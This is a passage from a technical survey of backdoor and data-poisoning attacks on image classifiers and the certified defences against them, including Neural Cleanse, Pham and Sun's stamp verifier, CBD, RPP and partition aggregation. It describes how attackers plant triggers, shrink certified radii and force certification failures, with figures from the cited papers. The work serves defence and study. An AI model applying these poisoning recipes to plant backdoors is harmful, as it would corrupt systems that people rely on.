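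The comparison mainly concerns weak attacks. If the attacker can also mislabel the poisoned images, ordinary training offers no protection either. In that case, the patch succeeded 100% of the time on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network. Robust training also made one defence more effective. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and retrains the network to ignore it, reduced the success rate of a complex trigger on CIFAR-10 from 92.7% to 1.2% after adversarial training, but only from 99.7% to 39.3% after ordinary training with mislabelled poison.

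In later experiments, robust training helped the attacker only up to a certain training radius. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, called the earlier finding "incomplete" because it ignored the size of the changes used in training. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 checkerboard, again without changing labels. Backdoor success rose with the L∞ training radius, reaching 100% at 12/255. At 16/255 it dropped to nearly zero, but accuracy on clean images had also fallen to about 70%.

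Training on images with slightly displaced pixels worked much better against the checkerboard, possibly because, as Gao and colleagues suggest, moving the pixels distorts the pattern. It reduced the attack's success rate to 3.03% while keeping 84.21% accuracy, compared with 94.82% accuracy for ordinary training. The same method did poorly against a cartoon figure blended into the whole image, but L∞ training at 4/255 reduced that attack's success rate from 98.47% to 4.56%. Combining the two methods reduced the average success rate of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 to 2.44%, with an average accuracy of 81.60%.

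*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) also reports a favourable result from experiments on poisoned data, in which adversarial training kept the backdoor's success rate between 0% and 5%, compared with 100% under ordinary training. The effect of robust training therefore seems to depend on how well the changes used in training disrupt the trigger, which a defender usually doesn't know. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarises this literature by saying only that robustness to certain attacks may increase vulnerability to backdoors.

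Some triggers work even though no attacker planted them. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a search for such "natural backdoors" in five adversarially trained ImageNet networks. In networks trained with small L2 radii, the search consistently found triggers that had success rates above 70% and were no bigger than those attackers typically plant. At a training radius of 5.0, the triggers it found were too big to count as natural backdoors. These results and Gao's concern adversarial training, so they are only indirect evidence about networks trained for certification.

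### Poisoning that shrinks the certified radius

An attacker can also target the certificates. Mehra and colleagues altered the training images of a single class so that a network trained on them would have small certified radii for that class. They kept the labels correct and changed each pixel by at most 0.1 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10. The attack needs no trigger and doesn't change the test images.

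The poisoning attack is formulated as two nested optimisation problems. The inner problem trains a robust network on the current poisoned images, and the outer problem adjusts those images to reduce the network's average certified radius on the target class.

A one-dimensional example shows why this can work. Suppose a least-squares classifier separates two equally large classes, with its boundary halfway between their averages. A point's certified radius is then its distance from the boundary. If the attacker shifts every training point in the left-hand class left by ε, the class average moves left by ε and the boundary by ε/2. The test points have not moved, so those on the left are now closer to the boundary and have smaller certified radii.

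Poisoning had its largest effect on ships in CIFAR-10, for a network trained on images with added noise of strength 0.25. The average certified radius fell from 0.52 to 0.06, and the share of ships that the network classified correctly with a certified radius above zero fell from 85.8% to 26.8%. Across three training methods, two datasets and several noise levels, poisoning reduced the average radius by between 25% and 89%. The poisoned images also worked against training methods and larger networks that Mehra and colleagues had not designed them for.

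The smaller radii are correct for the poisoned network. Unlike a backdoor, this kind of poisoning shows up when a developer certifies clean test inputs. The developer still needs to know what radii to expect, since a low average for one class might just mean that the class is difficult.

### Triggers that block certification

Lorenz and colleagues planted a backdoor that leaves the certificates on clean inputs almost unchanged but prevents certification when the trigger is present. The attack targets systems that certify predictions online and must use a fallback whenever the verifier cannot certify a label. An attacker who can force the fallback can overload human reviewers or make a self-driving car repeatedly hand control back to its driver.

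Lorenz and colleagues poisoned the training set by adding images equal to 1% of its size, each with a white 4×4 patch in the upper left corner and a random label. Since the patch then predicts no particular label, the network's scores for images that contain it tend to be too close together for the verifier to prove which is highest. They trained a separate small MNIST network for each radius and compared ordinary, adversarial and certified training. The last three columns of the table give the share of inputs on which the verifier certified the label, whether or not it was correct.

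| Training | L∞ radius | Clean inputs, poisoned network | Triggered inputs, unpoisoned network | Triggered inputs, poisoned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 86.6% | 88.3% | 15.6% |
| Ordinary | 0.04 | 13.7% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 0.02 | 91.5% | 92.3% | 15.7% |
| Adversarial | 0.04 | 28.8% | 33.8% | 0.0% |
| Certified | 0.02 | 97.2% | 97.2% | 33.8% |
| Certified | 0.05 | 94.8% | 94.8% | 93.6% |

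Lorenz and colleagues report in the final version of *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2023) that poisoning 1% of the data can cause the fallback on up to 100% of inputs with the trigger. That maximum may overstate the attack's effect. In the earlier results in the table, certification fell to zero only at radii of 0.04 and 0.05, and only for networks without certified training. At those radii, the verifier already failed on 66% or more of triggered inputs for unpoisoned networks. The rows for 0.02 are better evidence of what the attack adds, because unpoisoned networks were nearly always certifiable at that radius.

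The trigger can slow the system considerably even at 0.02. Lorenz and colleagues calculate the average time per input as the model's running time plus a times the fallback's time, where a is the share of inputs the verifier cannot certify. They estimate that a person, acting as the fallback, needs about 1,000 times as long as the model. For the adversarially trained network, a rises from 7.7% to 84.3% when every input carries the trigger, so the average time per input rises from 78 to 844 times that of a single model run.

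The last row of the table is arguably the worst outcome for a user, even though its high certification rate makes it look like a successful defence. The verifier certified 93.6% of triggered inputs, but accuracy on those inputs, averaged over the five networks with certified training, was 8.8%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. Most of the certificates must therefore be for wrong labels, which a system with online certification would return without using its fallback. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that certified training at large radii pushes the network towards a confident answer even when the training labels are random.

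An attacker who controls the training can be more precise. Lorenz and colleagues added one term to the training loss that rewards failed certification of triggered images and another that rewards classifying them correctly. At a radius of 0.05, the resulting network had certificates for 94.1% of clean inputs and none of the triggered ones. It still classified 98.6% of triggered inputs correctly, so testing its accuracy on them would not reveal the backdoor.

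The poisoning attack also worked on German traffic signs. With certified training and a radius of 0.005, the certified share of triggered signs fell from 83.0% to 40.8%. Existing backdoor defences were largely ineffective on the digits. Neural Cleanse found no suspicious label because it searches for a small change that sends every image to the same label, and this backdoor has no target label. Removing the least active 75% of neurons in one layer of an ordinarily trained network raised the certified share of triggered digits from 15.6% to 38.0%, still far below the 90.8% for clean digits.

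## Certifying that no trigger of a given kind works

A trigger is useful to an attacker because one pattern works on many inputs. Claim (b) in the table of claims is that no trigger in a given family T produces the attacker's label y\* on a fraction q or more of inputs. T can include full-contrast patches, which lie far outside most certified radii, so a verifier for claim (b) can expose backdoors that local certificates miss.

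The backdoored two-input model computes z = (x₁ − 0.5) + 20·ReLU(x₂ − 0.9) and outputs "positive" when z is above zero. Let T contain every trigger that overwrites x₂ with one fixed value between 0 and 1. The label becomes "positive" at the clean input (0.2, 0) if that value is above 0.915, and at (0.4, 0) if it is above 0.905, so any value above 0.915 works on both inputs. In the honest model x₂ has no effect, so no trigger in T works on either input. The two models have the same local certificates on clean inputs, but claim (b) is true of one and false of the other.

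### One change shared by many inputs

Local certificates already give a weak form of claim (b), since certified accuracy limits how many inputs a small trigger can make the model misclassify. The limit is weak because it also covers attackers who pick a different change for each image.

Suppose a trigger adds the same number δ, between −0.3 and 0.3, to every input. Three inputs have margins of 0.2 − δ, 0.2 + δ and 0.5 − δ, where the margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other. A verifier that checks each input separately can certify only the third, because the first fails at δ = 0.3 and the second at δ = −0.3. But no single δ makes both fail, so at least two of the three inputs are still classified correctly whichever δ the attacker picks.

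Checking inputs one at a time gives the share that withstand every change in T. This is never larger than the share that withstand the single worst change, which is the share that limits an attacker with a single trigger.

### Searching for a stamp that works on a whole set

Pham and Sun take T to be every rectangular stamp of a given size, with any pixel values, at any position that is the same on every image. Their experiments use 3×3 stamps, which fit on a 28×28 digit in 676 positions. The core of the method is a program that takes K images and a target label and tries to prove that no stamp gives all K images that label. At each position it does the following:

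1. It treats the nine covered pixels as unknowns between 0 and 1, and keeps the other pixels of each image as they are.
2. For each image, it computes linear bounds on the network's scores. These yield a condition that the nine unknowns must satisfy if the stamp is to give that image the target label.
3. It joins the conditions for all K images. The same nine unknowns appear in each condition, because the same stamp goes on every image.
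4. A solver looks for nine values that satisfy all the conditions together. If none exist, no stamp at this position works on the whole set.

The program returns SAFE if it can rule out every position. One image is often enough to rule out a position. If the target label's highest possible score on that image is below another label's lowest possible score, the program moves on without calling the solver.

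Because the bounds are approximate, the solver may return a stamp that doesn't work. In the two-input model, the linear upper bound on the score is x₁ − 0.5 + 2x₂ when x₂ can be anything from 0 to 1. The two inputs then require x₂ > 0.15 and x₂ > 0.05, so the solver might return 0.5, which changes neither label. If a stamp fails, the program runs an optimisation that adjusts it to raise the target's score. This can also fail, because the true score does not depend on x₂ around 0.5, and a search that follows the slope could miss the real trigger above 0.915. The program would then return UNKNOWN, so a failed search never leads to a false SAFE.

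### From a set of images to a success rate

A SAFE result rules out only stamps that work on every image in the set. Real triggers sometimes fail, so Pham and Sun run the program on many random sets and count the SAFE results.

If some trigger has a success rate of at least q, it works on all K independently chosen random images with probability at least q^K. The program can return SAFE only when no trigger works on all K images, so it does so for at most 1 − q^K of random sets. For q = 0.9 and K = 5, this limit is 0.41, so a SAFE rate above 41% is evidence that no trigger has a success rate of 90% or more.

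A sequential test determines when the evidence is strong enough. After each set, it compares how likely the results are under a SAFE rate slightly above the limit (0.42) and under one slightly below it (0.40). With both error rates at 1%, the test accepts the higher rate once the results are 99 times as likely under it. Each SAFE result multiplies this ratio by about 1.05, so reaching 99 takes at least 95 sets. In the worked example, on a small network with three hidden layers, the test took 95 sets for target label 0 and 188 for label 2, which implies 133 SAFE results and 55 others for label 2.

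The 1% error rate applies to each label separately, so the chance of wrongly clearing at least one of ten labels could be as high as 10%. The test can also fail to clear a network that has no general trigger, because a different stamp might work on each random set. With K = 1 this would happen constantly, since some stamp can usually make the network misclassify any one image. A larger K makes such coincidences rarer but raises the limit that the SAFE rate has to exceed.

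The table shows how much computation this trade-off requires. The number of sets is for the error settings of the worked example, with a SAFE result every time. The last column gives the average time per target label for a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons, with a time limit of 10 hours.

| Success rate q | Images per set K | SAFE rate to beat | Fewest sets needed | Average time |
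|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 41% | 95 | 5 h 42 min |
| 0.9 | 10 | 65% | 150 | 8 h 13 min |
| 0.8 | 5 | 67% | 155 | 9 h 12 min |
| 0.8 | 10 | 89% | 206 | 10 h (limit) |

### Results on digit networks

Pham and Sun first tested the core program alone on 51 MNIST networks trained on clean data. Forty-five were very small, with three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons. For each network and each of the ten target labels, the program looked for a 3×3 stamp that worked on all of the first 100 test images, except those that the network misread or already gave the target label. It returned SAFE in 455 of 510 tasks, or 89%. These included every task on the six larger networks, the slowest of which took just under four hours. A SAFE answer rules out only stamps that work on every image in the set, so a stamp that works on all but one could still exist.

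The full test, with random sets and a success rate, was much harder to complete. It ran on six of the small networks with the four settings in the table, for a total of 240 tasks. Each task had a time limit of 2 or 10 hours, depending on depth. At q = 0.9 and K = 5, the test cleared three networks for all ten labels and a fourth for nine. At q = 0.8, many tasks on these four networks timed out.

On one clean network, the search found stamps for the labels 2 and 5 with success rates of at least 80%. Pham and Sun suggest that these are universal perturbations, single changes that happen to alter the label on many inputs. An UNSAFE result therefore shows that a working trigger exists, but not that anyone planted it.

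To test the search on planted triggers, Pham and Sun trained 45 more networks on data in which 20% of the images carried a white 3×3 square and a target label. The search recovered the exact square in 33 of them, taking 50 seconds on average. It never started on the other 12 because the attack had failed, either because the square worked on fewer than 80% of images or because the network gave every image the target label. The task was easier than a real inspection because the search used only images on which the planted square already fooled the network.

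### Small changes to the whole image

*Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) studies a trigger δ that is added to every image and may change every pixel by up to ε, whereas a stamp replaces a few pixels completely. The paper computes a lower bound on the network's accuracy under the worst such δ. This bound covers all target labels at once, because an image that is still classified correctly has not been given the attacker's label.

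For each image and each wrong label, the verifier computes a linear lower bound on the margin:

margin ≥ a·δ + b

The coefficients a and b differ from image to image, but δ is the same throughout. A local verifier would insert the worst δ for each image separately. Zeng and colleagues instead give all the bounds to a solver, which searches for the one δ that leaves the fewest images with positive bounds against every wrong label. The optimisation problem has a yes-or-no variable for whether each image is still certified, and others to select the wrong label with the lowest bound. The number of these variables depends on the number of images and labels, not on the size of the network. Solving the problem exactly, without linear bounds, is NP-hard even for one image.

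The table compares the two approaches using averages from three runs on 100 images each. Both columns give the share of images certified as correctly labelled.

| Network | Training | ε | Each image separately | One shared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | Ordinary | 8/255 | 52.3% | 63.3% |
| MNIST, four-layer | Ordinary | 8/255 | 40.7% | 52.0% |
| MNIST, large | Ordinary | 4/255 | 41.7% | 45.3% |
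| MNIST, four-layer | Adversarial | 32/255 | 54.3% | 67.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-2B | Adversarial | 3/255 | 28.7% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-4B | Adversarial | 1/255 | 51.0% | 54.7% |

The gain is largest when the separate bounds are moderately tight. For the large MNIST network at 8/255 and for ResNet-4B at 3/255, both methods certified nothing because the linear bounds were too loose.

These figures hold only for the images in the batch. Extending them to the population looks difficult, because the solver chose δ after seeing the images. Zeng and colleagues avoid the problem by considering the δ that is worst for the whole population. That δ does not depend on which images happen to be in the batch, so standard probability bounds limit how far its accuracy on the batch can exceed its accuracy in general. The solver's δ was the worst for the batch, so its certified accuracy there is no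 higher than that of the population's worst δ. With probability at least 1 − ξ, the true accuracy under any allowed change is therefore at least the batch figure minus a slack τ, where

(1 + 4τ) ln(1 + 4τ) − 4τ = (4/n) ln(1/ξ)

and n is the number of images. At 90% confidence, the slack is about 11.5 percentage points for 100 images and 3.5 for 1,000. With 1,000 images, Zeng and colleagues concluded that the ordinarily trained four-layer MNIST network keeps an accuracy of at least 84.73% under every shared change of up to 6/255. No trigger of that size can then mislabel more than 15.27% of digits from the same population.

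The bound can be very loose. For one ordinarily trained network at 16/255, the certified accuracy was 0.33%, although the best of three attacks lowered accuracy only from 99.03% to 98.62%. Interval bound training raised the certified accuracy of the same architecture to 95.66%. Zeng and colleagues label this experiment CIFAR-10, but such accuracies would be extraordinary for that dataset and look more like MNIST results.

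Against real backdoors, the method worked only for faint triggers. When the attacker blended in a pattern that changed pixels by at most 5/255, the poisoned network's certified accuracy collapsed before ε reached 5/255, much earlier than when the same network was trained on clean data. With a full-contrast patch, the certificates of the poisoned and clean networks looked similar.

For such patches, Zeng and colleagues propose a different use of the bounds, which requires the suspect training data. The defender trains ten networks adversarially on this data, feeds them random noise and compares the certified figures for each label. In their experiments, the backdoor's target label stood out, probably because adversarial training had made the networks rely more heavily on the trigger. This detection method is experimental, and its certificates don't prove that a backdoor is present or absent.

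### Detectors that must raise an alarm

A guarantee can also apply to detection. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) proves that its detector flags any backdoored model whose trigger is small enough and still works under enough noise. If the detector doesn't flag a model, the model has no backdoor of that kind. The attacker may control the whole training process, while the defender has the finished model and a small set of clean images but no training data.

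The detector relies on the local dominant probability. To compute it, the defender takes one correctly classified image from each class, makes many copies of each with random Gaussian noise, and records the share of each image's copies that receives each label. Averaging these shares over the images gives one figure per label, and the largest is the local dominant probability. In a clean model with four classes and mild noise, almost every copy receives the same label as its original image, so the result is about 0.25. If a backdoor sends 40% of the noisy copies of three images to the fourth label, and all copies of the fourth image keep that label, its average is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1)/4 = 0.55.

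A backdoor has this effect because the region that produces the attacker's label extends around each triggered image. If the trigger is small, the noise around the clean image reaches into that region. The mathematics of randomized smoothing shows by how much. Let π be the share of noisy copies of a triggered image that still receive the attacker's label, taking the lowest value over the sampled images. Let Δ be the largest L2 size of the trigger on those images and σ the strength of the noise. Moving the cloud of noisy copies back from the triggered image to the clean one lowers the share to no less than

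Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ)

This holds for every sampled image and so also for their average. If the detector raises an alarm whenever the local dominant probability exceeds a threshold s, it is certain to do so when

Δ < σ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s))

With σ = 1, s = 0.4 and π = 0.95, any trigger smaller than about 1.90 is certain to raise the alarm. If only 60% of noisy triggered copies receive the attacker's label, the limit drops to about 0.51. The formula assumes exact probabilities, but the detector estimates them from 1,024 noisy copies of each image, so a trigger just below the limit might go undetected.

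The threshold comes from conformal calibration, which compares a new score with scores from known clean cases. The defender trains, say, 100 "shadow" models on the clean images, with the same architecture as the suspect model, and computes the local dominant probability of each. At a significance level of 5%, the detector flags a model that scores higher than at least 95 of them. Shadow models learn from little data and sometimes have unusually high scores, so Xiang and colleagues let the defender discard some of the highest scores as outliers. If the defender discards 20, the detector flags a model that scores higher than at least 76 of the remaining 80.

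This adjustment weakens the guarantee about false positives. Xiang and colleagues assume that honest models, which usually learn from more data, tend to score no higher than shadow models. Under that assumption, they bound the false-positive rate by a random quantity that depends on which shadow models the defender trained. With 100 shadow models, this bound averages about 6% if there are no outliers and about 25% if there are 20.

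To measure how often the guarantee applies, Xiang and colleagues created 50 attacks per dataset, each with a random trigger of limited L2 size and a success rate of at least 90%. GTSRB contains German traffic signs and SVHN contains house numbers. "Guaranteed" is the share of attacks that meet the condition that guarantees an alarm, and "detected" is the share that caused one. The figures are the best over several noise strengths and outlier settings, so they are somewhat optimistic. The false alarm rates are for the settings used for the smaller triggers.

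| Data | Size up to 0.75: guaranteed | Detected | False alarms | Size 0.75–1.5: guaranteed | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 98% | 100% | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| SVHN | 84% | 100% | 0% | 76% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| TinyImageNet | 40% | 72% | 10% | 28% | 84% |

On CIFAR-10, larger triggers were no harder to guarantee against than smaller ones. Xiang and colleagues found that larger triggers sometimes tolerate noise better, which can offset the difficulty their size is expected to add.

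The guarantee was much weaker for ordinary patches. With 20 outliers, the detector flagged 90% of traffic-sign models backdoored with a 2×2 patch, but the guarantee covered only 15% of them. On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged 75% of models backdoored with the same patch and the guarantee covered 25%, but the detector also flagged 25% of the clean models. The detector did best on a faint chessboard pattern, for which the guarantee covered every attack on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

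Only someone who knows the trigger can calculate π and Δ, so a user inspecting an unknown model can't tell whether a possible backdoor meets the condition. An attacker who knows about the detector can choose a trigger that fails it. WaNet, an attack that warps each image slightly, evades the detector and falls outside its guarantee because a little noise disables its triggers. Xiang and colleagues point out that this sensitivity to noise allows a simple defence. When they classified each input by majority vote over 1,024 noisy copies, WaNet's success rate fell quickly with little loss of ordinary accuracy. The detection method also doesn't cover backdoors with several triggers or several target labels.

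### Finding poisoned training images

*RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to individual training images, in order to remove poisoned ones before the developer trains the final model. The attacker can contribute data but cannot interfere with training, and the defender needs a small set of images known to be clean.

The developer first trains a preliminary model on the suspect data, long enough for it to learn any backdoor. The detector then adds noise to the training images and scores each one by the largest change in the probability the model gives to any label, averaged over a few noisy copies. A trigger that works reliably keeps the model confident despite the noise, so a low score is suspicious. With 100 clean images for calibration and a significance level of 5%, the detector flags every training image whose score is no higher than the sixth-lowest clean score.

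Many defences fail when some classes are much larger than others, and scoring each image separately helps. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest. The detector found all the images poisoned with a simple patch, with 9.2% false positives, while several defences that rely on statistics for whole classes found none. It detected between 52.2% and 79.9% of the poisoned images in other attacks.

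Lin and colleagues state that detection is guaranteed when the trigger is larger than a certain size, the reverse of the condition in *CBD*. Their argument is less convincing because the size condition only keeps a lower bound on a poisoned image's score below the threshold. Detection requires the score itself to be below the threshold, and the score can lie well above its lower bound. The detection rates in the experiments, between 84.5% and 100% for patches with an L2 size of at least 0.8, are better evidence for the method than the stated guarantee.

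The false-positive rate also exceeded its theoretical bound. The bound is about 6% with these settings, but the measured rate reached 23.9% on SVHN, 29.6% on CIFAR-10 and 31.2% on TinyImageNet. The theory assumes that scores for clean training images and calibration images come from the same distribution. This may not hold, because the preliminary model has already seen the training images and may be more stable on them. If a developer has 50,000 images, 250 of them poisoned, a false-positive rate of 20% would remove almost 10,000 clean images.

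Lin and colleagues also tested attackers who know about the detector. One attacker used a trigger smaller than 0.8 and poisoned 10% of the data to make up for its weakness. The detector still found 99.7% of the poisoned images on balanced CIFAR-10 data, but only 46.5% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest. Another attacker added noise to the trigger on a fifth of the poisoned images and left their labels unchanged, which lowered detection to between 59.7% and 90.0%, depending on the class imbalance.

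### Triggers outside the guarantees

Claim (b) does not rule out a trigger that works on too few inputs. The clean-label patch of Weng and colleagues succeeded on 36.3% of inputs to an ordinary MNIST network, well below the rates of 80% and 90% that Pham and Sun certify. As q falls, the share of sets on which the program must return SAFE rises quickly, and at q = 0.5 with five images per set it exceeds 97%. Some backdoors also work on only one kind of input, such as photographs of one person. Pham and Sun's method can cover these if the defender draws all the images from one class and repeats the check for each class.

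A certificate can also miss triggers of unfamiliar shapes. Pham and Sun suggest that a defender who doesn't know the trigger's shape can certify against a square large enough to cover it. This is safe if the rest of the square looks the same on every image, as in the black margin of a digit. Otherwise, a smaller trigger leaves differing parts of the images visible inside the square, while the joint conditions assume that every pixel of the square is the same on all the images. A larger square also makes the bounds looser, and eventually the claim that no trigger works becomes false. A stamp as large as the image can replace any input with a picture of the target class, which an accurate model will classify as that class. No verifier can therefore certify an accurate model against stamps of that size, even if the model has no backdoor.

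Blended triggers mix a pattern into the original image, so the pixels they produce differ from one image to the next. If the mixing strength is known, Pham and Sun could include these triggers by changing the formula for the covered pixels. Other input-specific triggers are harder to describe. One published attack adds a realistic reflection, as if the photo had been taken through a window, and a verifier would need to know where the reflection falls in each image.

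The same difficulty applies to triggers with a meaning, such as a sunset tint or a particular object in the scene. Certifying a model against sunset tints requires a formula that defines which colour changes count as sunset tints. If the formula is too narrow, the attacker can use a tint just outside it. If it is broad enough to include every plausible tint, it also allows large changes to every pixel, and the bounds in these methods are usually too loose to prove anything about changes that large.

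## Certifying a prediction against changes to the training set

A verifier can rule out a trigger only if someone supplies a formula for it, and nobody can write a formula that covers every sunset tint. Claim (c) in the table of claims avoids this problem by limiting the attacker's changes to the training data instead. A poisoning certificate proves claim (c), which is that the prediction on a given input x, whether or not x contains a trigger, is the same for every training set within the poisoning budget.

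The certificate is useful even if the data are already poisoned, as long as the clean set lies within the budget. Suppose a web crawl returns 50,000 images, nine of which come from an attacker. The clean set of 49,991 is nine deletions away, so a certificate for nine insertions or deletions covers it, and the developer doesn't have to find the attacker's images. If the attacker contributed ten, the certificate doesn't cover the clean set, and the developer can't tell this from the certificate.

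### Deep Partition Aggregation

Ordinary training is hard to certify because a single example can affect every weight in the network. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, confine each example's influence to one small model in an ensemble, a group of models that vote:

1. A hash function assigns each training example to one of k parts. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after division by k.
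2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
3. Each model votes on a new input, and the ensemble returns the label with the most votes. If there is a tie, the label with the lower number wins.

The part an example is assigned to must depend only on the example itself. If the developer put the first thousand examples in one part, the next thousand in another and so on, an attacker could change every part by inserting one example at the top of the list, because this would push an example across every boundary. Training on the same examples must also always produce the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples before training and use the part's number as the random seed.

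Inserting or deleting one example now changes one part, and so at most one vote. The worst change moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which shortens the lead by two. Let n_c be the number of votes for the winning label c. The prediction is then certain to survive

ρ = ⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + t)) / 2⌋

insertions or deletions. The maximum is over all other labels c′, t is 1 if c′ would win a tie against c and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

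Suppose 34 of 50 models classify a digit as 3 and 16 classify it as 7. If nine votes change from 3 to 7, the result is a 25–25 tie, which goes to 3 because it is the lower number, so the certificate covers nine changes. If 7 had led 34 to 16 instead, nine changed votes would produce a tie that went to 3, so the certificate would cover only eight.

A replacement, such as stamping a trigger on an existing image, counts as one deletion and one insertion. It can change two models because the altered image may hash to a different part. With a lead of 18 votes, a prediction is therefore certified against nine inserted images but only four replaced ones.

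Using more parts raises the limit on any certificate, which is k/2 changes for k parts, but leaves each model with only 1/k of the data. With 1,200 parts on MNIST, the average model was right 76.97% of the time, the ensemble was right 95.85% of the time, and at least half of the test images had correct predictions certified against 448 changes. With 3,000 parts, the average model's accuracy fell to 49.54% and the ensemble's to 93.36%, while the number of changes certified for at least half of the images rose to 509. CIFAR-10 is harder to learn from small samples. With 50 parts, the ensemble's accuracy was 70.16% and half of the test images were certified against nine changes. With 250 parts, the ensemble's accuracy fell to 55.65% and the number of changes fell to five.

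Nine changes are 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and 448 are 0.75% of the MNIST training set. The weaker of the two CIFAR-10 attacks by Weng and colleagues altered 0.5% of the training images, or 250 images. Each replacement counts as two changes, so the attack made 500 changes, more than 50 times the number of changes certified for the typical CIFAR-10 image.

### Triggers of any size

The derivation does not depend on how the input x was produced, so if the attacker covers half of an image with a white square, the certificate for the resulting image is still valid.

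Suppose the attacker adds nine digits with a white square and the label 7, and they fall into nine different parts. A user later submits a 3 with the same square. Up to nine models may have learned the trigger, but the other 41 trained on the same examples they would have without the attack. If the vote is 34 to 16 for 3, the certificate guarantees that the clean ensemble would also have classified this image, with the square on it, as a 3.

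As with any certificate of claim (c), the clean ensemble's label could still be wrong, for example if a large square hides the stroke that distinguishes a 3 from a 7. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that aggregation protects against backdoors provided that the trigger would not succeed without poisoned training data.

An attacker who exceeds the budget can also get a wrong prediction certified against many changes. If triggered digits reach 40 of the 50 parts, the vote on a triggered 3 might be 40 to 10 for 7, which certifies the wrong label against 14 changes. The certificate is true, since every training set within 14 changes of the poisoned one gives the answer 7, but the clean set is at least 40 changes away. A wide lead is therefore not evidence that the data are clean. The developer needs some other reason to believe that the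 attacker kept to the budget, such as a limit on how many examples each contributor can supply.

Certifying a clean test set in advance shows how many of its predictions an attacker could change by poisoning alone, but it does not show how large the vote margins will be on inputs that contain a trigger. Protection against triggers therefore requires online certification, in which each prediction is certified as it is made. This adds almost no computation here because the certificate follows directly from the vote count.

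### Finite Aggregation

Deep Partition Aggregation assumes that every changed example takes a vote from the winning label, even if the affected model already voted for another label. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) gives a less pessimistic bound by including each example in the training data of several models.

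Finite Aggregation hashes the data into kd smaller parts, where d is a whole number, and uses each part to train d of kd models. Each model still trains on about 1/k of the data, and each example still reaches 1/k of the models. The advantage comes from knowing how the d models that share a part currently vote.

Suppose a changed example reaches four models, three of which vote for the winner and one for the runner-up. At worst, the three switch to the runner-up, shortening the lead by six votes. The fourth already votes for the runner-up, so it cannot shorten the lead further. A rule that deducted two votes for every affected model would subtract eight. To certify a prediction against m changes, the method calculates the worst-case reduction in the lead for every part and adds up the m largest, since the attacker may know which parts matter most.

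With k = 50 and d = 32 on CIFAR-10, the share of test images with correct predictions certified against ten changes rose from 46.44% to 50.31%. At 20 changes, it rose only from 19.36% to 19.93%. Ordinary Deep Partition Aggregation with more parts (k = 250) did much better against 20 changes, certifying 34.01% of images, although its accuracy without an attack was about 14 points lower.

These figures are for an attacker who can choose different poison for each test image, but a real attacker has to use one poisoned training set against all of them. Wang and colleagues calculated the difference this makes on CIFAR-10 for a single change to the training set, using ordinary Deep Partition Aggregation with 50 parts. Certifying each image separately guaranteed 67.85% accuracy, and accounting for the shared training set raised the guarantee to 68.79%.

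*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that better voting schemes would bring only limited gains. According to the conjecture, if a learner needs at least n clean examples to classify an input correctly, the number of poisoned examples that can be tolerated in a training set of N is at most proportional to N/n. An ensemble that splits the training set into parts of about n examples already has about N/n voters. So if the conjecture is true, both aggregation methods are within a constant factor of the best possible, as long as their models learn from as few examples as any learner could.

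Levine and Feizi's results for a weaker attacker, who can change labels but not images, show how much efficient learning can help. Against this attacker, every model can safely learn general visual features from all the images and use only the labels in its own part of the training set. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 models with 50 labels each reached a combined accuracy of 89.02%, and half of the test images were certified against 392 changed labels. The attacker cannot stamp a white square on a training image, but could still relabel images that already share some feature and use that feature as a trigger.

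### Smoothing over training sets

Randomized smoothing can use random versions of the training set instead of fixed parts. The developer draws many versions, trains a model on each and counts the models' predictions as votes. If the attacker's changes barely alter the distribution of these random versions, the vote shares cannot change much either.

In an early study, *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) concluded that smoothing could in principle certify models against backdoors, but that the methods then available had limited effect.

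RAB, the method by Weber and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise to every training image. If we treat the whole training set as one long input, the radius formula of Cohen and colleagues applies to it. With noise of strength σ = 1 and vote shares of 99% and 1%, the certificate holds only if the combined L2 size of the attacker's patterns is below 2.33. A white 3×3 square on a black background has size 3, so stamping it on a single image exceeds the limit. Stamping it on a hundred images gives a combined size of √100 × 3 = 30, which at the same vote shares would require σ to be about 13, on pixels that range from 0 to 1.

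RAB's budget suits an attacker who makes a very faint change to many images. Adding a pattern of size 0.01 to all 13,007 training images of the digits 1 and 7 gives a combined size of about 1.1. Levine and Feizi point out that the largest certificate first reported for RAB on those digits was equivalent to two fully changed pixels in the entire training set.

*Cert-SSB* (2025) adjusts the noise strength for each sample, because some samples lie closer than others to the boundary between labels. The usual certificate assumes a single noise strength, so the method stores the regions it certifies and adjusts them as it processes more samples.

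Bagging, an older technique for improving accuracy, leaves the images unchanged and randomizes which ones each model sees. Jia, Cao and Gong turned it into a certificate in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020). Each model trains on k examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the n available. If the attacker has replaced m of them, the chance that a model sees at least one is

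p = 1 − (1 − m/n)^k

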